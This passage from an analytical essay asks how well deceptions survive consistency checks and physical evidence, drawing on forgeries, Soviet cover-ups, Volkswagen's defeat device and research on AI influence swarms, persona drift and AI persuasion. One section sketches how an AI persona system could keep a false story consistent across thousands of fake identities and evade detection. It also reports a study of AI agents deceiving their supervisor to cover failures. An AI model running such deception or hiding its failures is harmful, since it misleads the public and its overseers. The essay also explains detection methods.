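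Between 2014 and 2016, the operators had instead run several long-lasting characters. The most successful was a sarcastic Russian-language blogger whom the researchers call the Blue Man. He published at least 226 posts on six platforms, and readers replied to him. The operators gave up most of the other characters in mid-2016, perhaps because they thought the small audience was not worth the risk of detection. The Blue Man was in fact among the first accounts that Facebook exposed.

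When a blogger keeps the same identity, readers can come to trust him because they remember what he wrote last month, but investigators can also connect his posts. Giving up that identity makes the posts harder to connect and loses the readers' trust. Secondary Infektion's operators chose safety, and the security company Recorded Future (2021) found the operation still active in August 2021. It was impressive at hiding the people behind it, but it deceived very few readers.

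### Witnesses who agree too well

A deceiver who removed every contradiction could create a different problem. Agreement normally makes witnesses more credible, but only if they are independent. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) gives an example with three equally reliable witnesses, two of whom report seeing white and one black. The calculation gives an 83% chance that each of the first two really saw what they reported, and a 76% chance for the third.

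In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how a small chance that witnesses are not independent affects a police line-up in which every witness picks the suspect. They assumed that the suspect was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a 1994 experiment, 48% of witnesses failed to pick out the culprit when he was in the line-up, so each witness has a 52% chance of picking a guilty suspect. When the culprit was absent, 80% still picked somebody. Spread evenly over six people, that gives each witness a 13.3% chance of picking an innocent suspect.

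Gunn and colleagues then assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect is the only one who fits the description. In a biased line-up each witness picks him with a probability of 90%, guilty or not. If n witnesses all pick him, Bayes' rule gives:

P(guilty) = [0.99 × 0.52^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n] / [0.99 × (0.52^n + 0.133^n) + 0.02 × 0.9^n]

Ten witnesses would all identify a guilty man in a fair line-up with probability 0.52^10, and multiplying by the 0.99 chance that the line-up is fair gives 0.00143. They would almost never all identify an innocent man in a fair line-up. A biased line-up contributes 0.01 × 0.9^10, or 0.00349, whether the man is guilty or innocent. The chance of guilt is therefore (0.00143 + 0.00349) / (0.00143 + 0.00349 + 0.00349), or about 59%, and the chance that the line-up was biased rises from 1% to 83%.

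| Witnesses, all in agreement | Chance of guilt if no line-up is biased | Chance of guilt if 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 52% |

With a 1% risk of bias, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same insight in an ancient Jewish rule. The Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if every judge found him guilty. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to put off the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

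In the invented town, a single author behind all the messages is the equivalent of the biased line-up. If thirty residents hear from thirty cousins, and every cousin gives the same hour of departure, number of buses and cause of the leak, a common author becomes the more likely explanation. A biased line-up is not evidence for or against guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back only to 50%. But someone who secretly writes thirty people's messages is probably lying, and if nine in ten such stories are false, the probability that this one is true falls towards 10%.

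But agreement is suspicious only on matters that honest people often get wrong. Suppose each honest witness is right 99% of the time, as people would be about whether their own town was empty, and there is a 1% chance that somebody controls all the reports. After ten unanimous reports, the probability that they are true is still about 99%. So the residents have less reason to suspect cousins who all agree that they left than cousins who all remember the same number of buses.

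A deceiver who knows this can add mistakes on purpose. They have to be harmless ones that real people make, such as disagreeing about the time of departure, and somebody has to make sure they don't create a serious contradiction elsewhere.

### Why contradictions often do no harm

Honest people often contradict one another. At the error rate in the line-up experiment, two independent witnesses who look at the same guilty man will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48). If two messages from a deceiver conflicted 60% of the time, finding a conflict would multiply the odds of deception by only 1.2. A contradiction is strong evidence of deception only if honest people rarely produce that kind. For example, a real emperor might misremember a date, but he wouldn't list a city among the great churches before the city existed.

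Somebody also has to see both of the messages that contradict each other. A reader who sees a random 1% of messages has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both. In a town of 10,000 such readers, one person on average would see both, and she may not remember the first when she reads the second.

People harmed by a forgery are the most likely to compare documents carefully, while those who like its contents have little reason to look. Ten popes found the Donation useful, and a scholar serving a pope's opponent refuted it in detail. History Today recounts that Tsar Nicholas II wrote in his copy of the *Protocols* that all of it was "undoubtedly genuine". Similar eagerness helped get the forged Hitler diaries published in 1983. Sceptical professions don't offer much protection either. When the *Protocols* appeared in English in 1920, The Times and The Spectator deplored their antisemitism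 but still called for an official inquiry into the conspiracy they described. The Spectator (1921) did not report that most of the text was plagiarised until Graves had published Joly's words next to it.

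## Whether AI can keep a false account consistent for millions of people

British officers could keep their double agents' stories straight with a central record because they had few agents. An organisation that wanted to write to every resident of the invented town while posing as a cousin would need thousands of personas, and a national government might need millions. Clerks could not check that many messages in time, but software might be able to.

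### One record for many writers

The system would start from one shared record of the false world, including details such as when the buses left and the name of the reception centre. Each persona, a person in whose name the AI writes, would also have its own memory. For a cousin, this would include her age, her writing style, what she has already said and what she could plausibly know. Someone in the northern centre, for example, shouldn't know what people in the southern one had for dinner. A third record would list what each resident has heard so far, and from whom. Before a message went out, a second AI would check its factual claims against all three records and send back any draft that contradicted them for rewriting.

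Political campaigns already use a lawful version of the shared record. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that texted American voters on behalf of candidates before the 2026 midterm elections. Each campaign loads its speeches, press releases and web pages into a knowledge base. The chatbot will discuss nothing else, according to the founder of Convos.ai, one of the suppliers. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. But unlike a cousin, who often has to improvise, a campaign's chatbot can decline a question its material doesn't cover.

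If two residents ask their cousins at the same moment whether the northern centre has showers, two copies of the AI may invent opposite answers before either answer is in the record. To prevent this, the organisation could let only one program add facts about the shared world, which would slow the replies, or it could let the copies improvise only about private matters, such as how well a cousin slept.

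Replies from residents cause a different problem. One may write back that the sports hall, the supposed reception centre, lost its roof in a storm last year. If nobody else has heard about the hall yet, the organisation can change the record. If 3,000 people have already heard about it, the organisation has to invent an explanation for the change and give it to all of them.

Any check will miss some contradictions. Suppose each of the 10,000 residents receives ten messages a day, 1% of the drafts contradict the record, and the check catches 99% of those. Ten of the 100,000 messages sent each day would then contain a contradiction. In a country of ten million people, the same system would send 10,000 such messages a day, but each person would receive one only about once every three years and would probably take it for a slip. The errors therefore threaten the deception mainly if people pool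 the messages they have received.

### Forecasts and simulations

Schroeder and colleagues expect influence campaigns to develop in this direction. The malicious AI swarms they describe have stable identities, memories and a shared goal. They vary their tone, adapt to people's reactions in real time and can work on several platforms with little human oversight. A single operator could run thousands of personas, which would adapt to local conditions and periodically synchronise with a central node. The swarm could also test millions of small variations of a message and spread the ones that work. Schroeder and colleagues predict that swarms could tell each community a different misleading story, creating "segmented realities" that keep groups apart.

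Most of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale. So far, evidence on how such swarms would behave comes mostly from simulations.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten agents ran a campaign for a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In one version, the campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they proposed tactics every five rounds, and a separate agent merged the proposals into a common plan. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds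 each time.

Knowing their teammates' names helped the campaigners almost as much as planning together. The share of their reposts that went to one another's posts rose from 82% to 96% when they learned who was on their side. With joint planning, it was 94%. No human gave them tactics, but some of the agents recommended that everyone adopt the same key phrases.

The campaigners also wrote very similar posts. Orlando and colleagues measured how close two posts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The campaigners' posts averaged between 0.89 and 0.91, against 0.61 to 0.63 for the ordinary users. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because ten agents promoting one candidate will write about the same subject. But the campaigners' similarity rose slightly as they coordinated more closely. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their tone and content. These agents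 did not do so on their own, so an organisation would have to work to make them sound like different people.

*IO Factory* tests a much larger group of personas. In its simulated campaign, a manager that never posts reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to operators, who post in public. A program checks each proposed action before it takes effect. After measuring the results, the manager can revise its guidance or return the campaign to an earlier phase. The main runs had 1,000 operators and an audience of 10,000 simulated civilians, and a further test had ten times as many of both. Running that many personas at once is therefore feasible, even with Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open-weight model.

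The simulation provides much less evidence about consistency. The program checks whether an operator may take an action at that point in the campaign, not whether the post agrees with what other operators have written. The civilians' beliefs change according to a formula that multiplies, among other things, how persuasive an AI judge finds a post, how far the civilian trusts its source and how often they have seen it before. The formula doesn't account for civilians noticing that two posts conflict, so the results can't show how contradictions would affect the campaign. Across 13 pairs of runs, each comparing the same population with and without the campaign, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. *IO Factory* warns that these numbers do not estimate real persuasion.

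### Staying in character

A persona can match the record and still be exposed if it gradually stops writing like the person it imitates. Researchers call this persona drift. *SPASM* (2026) measures it by questioning a separate copy of the model before each turn, which keeps the questions out of the main conversation. The researchers give the copy the same role and the conversation so far, then ask it a fixed set of questions about the character. The further its answers move from the original ones, the more the persona has drifted.

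In a 2024 test that *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. That model is long out of date, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work in which several kinds of model followed their instructions less well as conversations grew longer, and one study in which models eventually returned to their default way of responding. A likely reason is that the description of the role comes at the start of the conversation, and every new message adds text that competes with it.

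The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three open-weight models' internal activity for signs that they were leaving their usual role as a helpful assistant. The models drifted most in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy, and stayed stable in conversations about programming. An AI playing a cousin who comforts a frightened relative every night is having the riskier kind of conversation. However, a model could be prone to leaving the assistant's role but not the cousin's, or the reverse.

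These studies mostly follow one conversation that keeps growing. A deceiver could limit drift by having his system start afresh for every reply, with the cousin's description, a summary of what she has said and the last few messages. The summary would leave things out, so the cousin may forget a joke or a promise from three weeks earlier. Her relative might forgive this more readily than a sudden offer to help with anything else she needs.

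Measurements of how well a model keeps to a role do not show how long it can maintain a particular lie. *LH-Deception* (2025) comes closer by following AI agents that work for a supervisor over long series of tasks, but it counts how often they deceive, not how long each deception lasts. Models that needed more rounds to satisfy the supervisor deceived more often (a correlation of 0.72), probably because weaker models had more failures to cover up. It is still unknown whether the deceptions would have survived months of questions from someone who remembered the earlier answers.

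### When neighbours compare notes

Even perfect characters can't protect an organisation from exposure if it deliberately tells people different things. It has a reason to do this, because AI makes it easy to give each resident the version she is most likely to believe. A nurse might hear of a toxic gas and a farmer of poisoned groundwater, but the two may talk and find that their accounts differ.

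If each of the 10,000 residents discusses the news with one other person a day, the town has 5,000 such conversations daily. Suppose the residents pair up at random, and a share p₁ of them has heard one version of the facts, a share p₂ another, and so on. The expected number of conversations between people who have heard different versions is:

5,000 × (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …)

The squares are the chances that both people have heard the same version.

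| Versions of the facts | Conversations a day between people told different things |
|---|---|
| One for everybody | 0 |
| Two, with 1% of residents hearing the second | 99 |
| Two, evenly spread | 2,500 |
| Ten, evenly spread | 4,500 |
| One for each resident | 5,000 |

Most of the risk comes from adding a second version, which creates 2,500 risky conversations a day. Going from two versions to ten adds only 2,000 more. Even if only 100 residents hear a different version, they will have about 99 risky conversations a day, because nearly all of them will talk to someone who has heard the ordinary one. Most people won't notice a difference or won't care. But if one risky conversation in 100 makes both people wonder, two evenly spread versions will produce 25 puzzled pairs a day, or 25,000 among ten million people who talk to each other at the same rate.

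If the organisation knows who talks to whom, it could give each circle of friends and relations its own version, which is the town's equivalent of segmented realities. If 95% of conversations stayed inside a circle, only 250 a day would cross between versions. That is a tenth of the number for two randomly spread versions, but people who belong to two circles, such as a doctor or a shopkeeper, would still hear both versions repeatedly.

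Tone is much safer to tailor than facts. A nervous resident can get a gentle message and an impatient one a short message, as long as both describe the same gas, the same buses and the same hall. Private details can differ too, since nobody expects two cousins to have slept in the same room. The organisation can also choose which facts to stress. It can tell the nurse about the gas and the farmer about a leak into the groundwater if the record includes both, and if they compare notes, each just learns more of the story. But including both makes the story longer, which again gives people more to contradict.

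For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions about the midterm elections, twice with its memory of their earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards each user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the difference seems to have come from emphasis. Two users who compared such answers would probably not notice it. The effect is small and could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI intending it, but a deceiver could seek a larger one by the same means.

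### Private persuasion

Economists have studied when it helps a sender to tell people different things. In *Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2019), Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko consider a sender who knows the true situation and can message many receivers separately. Each receiver then decides whether to do what the sender wants. The receivers know the rule the sender uses to choose messages, and they draw the right conclusions from it.

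The town's road illustrates the model. Suppose it is truly dangerous on 30 days out of 100, residents know this rate, and each stays at home if the chance of danger is at least even. The organisation wants them at home on safe days too, so it can warn everybody on the 30 dangerous days and on 30 of the 70 safe ones. A warning is then right half the time, so residents still do best to obey it. If the organisation can write to people separately, it can instead warn a random 43% of residents (30 divided by 70) on every safe day. Each resident receives as many false warnings as before, but they now fall on different days for different people.

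The choice depends on what the organisation gains from each additional person who stays at home. Arieli and Babichenko show that if each one is worth more than the last, the sender should make the messages agree as far as he can, and if each is worth less, he should spread them out. The organisation would use separate warnings if it only wanted to thin the traffic every day. But it needs the road completely empty to stop anyone from seeing the next town, so a road with 57% of its usual travellers is almost useless to it. Private messages therefore add little to a deception that a single traveller can ruin, even if the travellers never talk to each other.

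Separate warnings work less well when residents talk to each other. Everybody gets a warning on a dangerous day, so a resident with a warning who meets someone without one knows that the road is safe. If 43% of residents get a warning on a safe day and each talks to one random person before deciding, only 18% (43% squared) stay at home, because both people in a pair must have a warning. An organisation that expects this can warn about 65% of residents instead, so that both people have a warning in 43% of pairs and stay at home.

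This recovery is an example of a more general result. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies receivers who see some of the messages meant for others, as people in a social network do. It proves that the sender loses nothing from this as long as no receiver sees everything another sees. Two friends who show each other everything have to be counted as one person. So in theory a sender can adapt to people talking to each other, if he knows in advance who shares messages with whom.

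The theory makes deception look easier than it would be in practice. Its receivers already know that some warnings are false, and discovering one does not change how they read the next. With 65% of residents warned, about 45% of conversations on a safe day would reveal a false warning to one of the speakers. In the model, that person goes out for the day and obeys warnings as usual the next day, but a real resident who believed the warnings were honest would have discovered the deception.

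### Whether better messages change minds

The evidence suggests that a deceiver would give up little persuasive power by telling everyone the same facts, which is less risky than telling people different ones. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI, including messages customised to the recipient and conversations with a chatbot. All four changed attitudes, but there was no evidence that customisation or conversation persuaded people much more than one generic message did. Results on conversation are mixed, however. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to an AI was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, or 52% with a stronger model.

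AI is persuasive when people agree to argue with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. They shifted participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

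The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

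A deceiver can make claims up without becoming less persuasive in a single conversation, but staying consistent across many conversations is harder. If 10,000 residents each have one conversation in a day, with 37 claims in it, the organisation has made 370,000 claims that residents can repeat to one another. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were strangers who had no reason to compare what they had heard. Short, vague messages best protect a false account from contradiction, but they gave the AI no advantage over a good human debater.

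The effect also fades. Among participants who responded to a follow-up five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A deceiver who needs people to hold an opinion for years would have to keep persuading them, adding more claims each time.

Outside an experiment, people may never start a conversation about the subject on which an AI is meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the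 covert chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. Users seldom raise the subject with a covert chatbot, and it cannot make them sit through a debate. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues that AI's performance in studies has not carried over to the real world. The American midterms of November 2026 fit this view. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that foreign campaigns struggled to reach real voters. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. Experts told CNA that other campaigns may not have been discovered yet.

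All these experiments concern opinions on policy, and people have often heard the other side of those debates. But if residents are told that the next town is empty, most have no prior opinion to defend, and they may believe the claim because they see no reason for anyone to lie. Deceiving them in this way takes less persuasive skill than changing their political opinions, so an AI's skill in argument may add little.

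### An institute made of other people's work

A deceiver with AI can still neglect consistency, as the Russian operators of the International Burke Institute did. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes this fake think tank, which the operators promoted in disguised comments. On its website, the institute claimed to have world-famous experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

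The operators took less care with the website than with the comments. An article on Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that coalition of red, yellow and green parties the "traffic light" coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so a machine had probably translated the article from a Slavic language. The description of a Telegram channel that posed as an American news outlet offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operators had used ChatGPT to make the channel's profile picture, but evidently not to check its description.

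OpenAI sampled 36 articles that the website linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Copying gave the institute real scholarship without having to produce it, but anybody could find the originals, just as they could find Joly's satire, a source for the *Protocols*. The operators also wrongly credited a migration study to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used her photograph. They may have confused her with Kate Hooper, one of the study's actual authors.

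An AI could have written 36 original articles in fluent English and checked them for stray Russian words, but it could not have made the experts agree to belong to the institute. Brandt reports in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that the website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had ever heard of the institute. No internal record can prevent that kind of contradiction, because it can't control what people outside the operation say. Invented experts would have been safer, but they would have had no existing reputation to make the institute credible.

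The errors did little damage by themselves. The website was registered in February 2025, and OpenAI exposed the operation 18 months later. OpenAI had found it by investigating social media posts that its own model had written. Few people read the posts, although the operators' Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

### Comparing messages by machine

AI also makes contradictions easier to find. A group of suspicious residents could collect their messages, have an AI list every factual claim by subject, and read only the claims that conflict. If they did not trust the town's network, they could run an open-weight model offline on a laptop. But they would first have to meet and agree to show one another their private messages, and software does not make that easier.

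If 100 residents pooled a month of messages, they might find surprisingly few contradictions. At the error rate assumed earlier, one message in 10,000 contradicts the record, so their 30,000 messages would contain about three. Real evacuees would contradict one another far more often, so the scarcity of contradictions would be better evidence of deception than the contradictions themselves. To tell whether the number was unusually low, the residents would need some genuine messages for comparison, such as those from an earlier flood.

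The method of the ChatGPT study could also work here. Two AI judges rated every answer without knowing whether it was personalised, and their ratings showed an average difference of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, which no single user could have seen. Residents could all put the same question to their cousins and compare the answers for differences in what the organisation tells nurses and farmers.

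The cousins' prose may also reveal that the same model wrote it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a program trained on samples of several models' writing can identify which model wrote a text with very high accuracy. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's stylistic patterns persist in smaller models trained to imitate it and in differently adapted versions of it. Paraphrasing and removing obvious cues made the model harder to identify, but a substantial trace remained. A deceiver can reduce the risk by using several models for the personas, but then has to keep them all consistent with the same record.

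A shared style is weak evidence in a place where honest people also let chatbots write for them. Thirty real cousins who polished their texts with the same app would share a style too. Similarities in timing, wording and content across many accounts are stronger evidence, and platforms already use them to find coordinated campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detectors continuously and let outsiders audit them. They expect operators to respond by training their swarms to imitate real popular movements, so they hope to make deception slower and more expensive rather than to stop it. The invented town lacks this defence because the organisation that would have to run the detector also writes the messages.

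## Contact with physical reality

Even if an AI made every message in the invented town agree that the next town was empty, the next town would still be full of people. A false claim implies observations that will not occur, in this case empty streets and locked shops. The truth also leaves traces that the deceiver did not plan and may not know about, such as a lorry driver's regular deliveries of flour to the bakery there.

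How much an observation should change a resident's mind about a claim depends on how likely the observation would be if the claim were true. Suppose she is 99% sure that the authorities have evacuated the next town, and then sees from a hill that its street lamps are on. They would certainly be on if the town were inhabited, but she thinks there is a one in three chance that timers would light them in an empty town. Seeing them triples the odds that the story is false, but she should still be 97% sure it is true. If she instead walks over and buys a loaf of bread, which she thinks would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in an evacuated town, she should be 99% sure the story is false.

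### What a geologist can read from a pebble

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that cause and effect connect every fact to others, so someone who lies about one fact may have to lie about the next. A man who invents a business trip has to invent a client, and then a reason why nobody can ring his boss. Yudkowsky also imagines falsely telling a geologist that a pebble comes from a particular beach. The geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, and a liar who knows little about rocks cannot predict which detail will expose the lie.

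Yudkowsky grants that many lies never come out, and claims only that liars underestimate the risk. His own examples show some of the limits on what physical evidence can reveal. In theory a penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but nobody could tell from the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails. In a later essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, a liar picks up a pebble in a driveway and tells a geologist it came from a beach. Yudkowsky mentions that a geologist wrote in to say that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so a geologist could not tell the difference.

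A physical trace exposes a lie only if someone who can interpret it has access to it and a reason to examine it. Most people don't have the training to interpret geological evidence, for example.

### Thread from the wrong decade

On 22 April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that one of its reporters had found Hitler's diaries. Konrad Kujau had forged all of them. *Stern* had paid more than 9.3 million marks for 62 volumes, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Stern präsentiert die „Hitler-Tagebücher“ (April 1983)*.

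Experts examined some of the papers before publication, but they looked mainly at the handwriting. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, the archivist Josef Henke recalls that a police laboratory concluded in May 1982 that the writing seemed to be Hitler's, and that an American and a Swiss expert agreed. In March 1983 a federal police scientist warned that at least one sheet might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime, and wanted a second opinion. *Stern* published without waiting for it. The magazine let Henke take away three complete volumes only after the announcement.

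A federal laboratory in Berlin then took tiny samples from the volumes for 1934, 1941 and 1943. In *Zur Altersbestimmung von Papieren*, a lecture on dating paper, the laboratory's chemist Werthmann lists what it found:

| Material | Year on the volume | When manufacturers began to use or produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Perlon sewing thread | 1934 | First patent in 1938 |
| Whiteners in the writing paper | All three | After 1945, on an industrial scale |
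| Polyester in the binding gauze | 1941 | 1953 |
| Semi-chemical wood pulp in the covers | 1934 and 1941 | Mid to late 1950s, on an industrial scale |

Several other tests found nothing wrong with the fibres in the writing paper, the mineral fillers or the red cord of the seal, all of which could have come from Hitler's time. Radiocarbon dating has an error of more than 50 years, so it is useless for modern paper. Kujau had got many of the materials right, probably without trying, but any wrong one could expose the forgery.

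The text had similar faults. Kujau copied much of it from a post-war collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes, and added mistakes of his own. In 1937 Hitler congratulated a general on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army, but in the diary the general congratulates Hitler, who was 48 and could not have joined fifty years earlier.

The government announced on 6 May that the diaries were forgeries, two weeks after *Stern* had presented them. Henke thought that exposing them had not been very difficult, and that any historian who knew the period could have done it. The reporters and managers at *Stern* had kept the magazine's own historians away from the project. The forgery survived for at least a year while they controlled access to the diaries.

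### An alarm in Sweden

The Soviet government could not keep the evidence of the Chernobyl accident to itself in this way. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986. The authorities told the outside world nothing, which was secrecy rather than a lie by the distinction drawn earlier. But wind carried the radioactive material north-west, and Kyiv Post's *The discovery* reports that rain fell on parts of Sweden the next day.

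On Monday morning an employee's shoes set off a radiation detector at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 km away. The managers suspected their own plant and sent about 800 people away. But a chronology published by Laka records that by ten o'clock the staff had found all three reactors clean.

In *Monitoring the fallout*, Jensen and Lindhe of Sweden's radiation protection institute describe how the country located the source. High readings all along the east coast ruled out a leak at one Swedish plant. A defence laboratory established that the material came from a reactor, not a bomb. (The two leave different mixtures. Caesium-134, for instance, builds up in a running reactor, but a bomb produces hardly any.) Meteorologists calculated every day where the air over Sweden had come from, and that morning's results pointed towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. Suspicion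 fell first on a Lithuanian power station, which was much closer than Chernobyl.

That evening, after less than three days of silence, the Soviet government admitted in a few sentences that there had been an accident. The silence might not have lasted much longer anyway, because the authorities had already evacuated the nearest town by bus. But the Swedes didn't need information from any of the evacuees. They didn't need new equipment either, because Sweden had set up about 25 monitoring stations in the late 1950s to measure fallout from weapons tests.

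### Sixty-six deaths and a north wind

A much smaller release had gone unproved for over a decade. In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials blamed a military laboratory in the city. (Biopreparat, the secret weapons programme described earlier, was part of the same Soviet effort.)

The meat story was believable because anthrax had been common among the region's livestock since before 1917, and eating infected meat can cause the disease. The authorities also acted as if the story were true, putting up posters that warned people about uninspected meat and burning meat they found in vehicles at checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the case to specialists in the United States. Four of the Americans who attended, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible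 but wanted more evidence.

Meselson got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had already confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with relatives, notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies, and the government's list of families due compensation, which officials had compiled from KGB files. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported that the autopsies pointed to inhaled spores, which tainted meat would not explain.

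The researchers mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of the 66, counting three who lived in the affected area but worked elsewhere, were placed in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at the military laboratory. If 3% of the city's population spent their days in that strip, chance would have put only about two of the patients there. Bad meat sold by a butcher probably would not have produced cases in a straight line, though it could have produced a cluster. The same line continued beyond the city through six villages where animals had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 km from the laboratory.

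Five of the patients lived and worked well outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first patient fell ill on the 4th. Weather observations from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but not again before the first patient fell ill. During the rest of the month, it blew from that direction less than 2% of the time. The researchers got these observations from an archive in Boulder, Colorado, which was beyond the KGB's reach.

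The false account had lasted about 13 years when President Yeltsin said in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and 15 when the map appeared. The evidence emerged only when somebody mapped dozens of deaths and compared them with the wind, which no family could have done from what it knew about one death.

### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's engineers knew which measurement would expose them, and they rigged the result. In 2006 they began work on a diesel engine for the American market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat.

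American regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests using inputs including the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during a test, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the limit. The laboratory's instruments measured correctly throughout, and Volkswagen corrupted the test by changing how the car behaved during it.

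The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the tests that revealed the difference. It hoped to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers. It awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to do the work, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

In the spring of 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable analysers in three cars and drove them around California. One car also went to Washington State and back, nearly 4,000 km. Their report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), identifies the cars only as A, B and C, but A and B were Volkswagens. Over the regular routes, car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and car B 5 to 20 times. Car C, from another maker, met the limit except on hilly roads.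 On rollers in a California laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less. Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Before the drives, the team checked the cars' own computers for faults and found none.

Investigators can find a strange measurement without knowing its cause. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating and pointed out that three cars were too few for general conclusions. Volkswagen employees exploited this uncertainty for more than 18 months by giving the regulators data suggesting innocent technical problems. The company also updated the software in cars it had already sold, supposedly to improve them, but partly to help them recognise a test from the angle of the steering wheel.

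The regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* made it public two weeks later. By then Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of the cars in the United States, starting in 2008. The company could not eliminate the discrepancy found in the road tests, but proving its cause took a confession. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable instrument.

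The software could have defeated the portable analysers too if it had detected that a drive through Los Angeles was a test. Deceivers can also prepare for an inspection if its schedule is published or if they supplied the instrument.

### Choosing a claim that few can check

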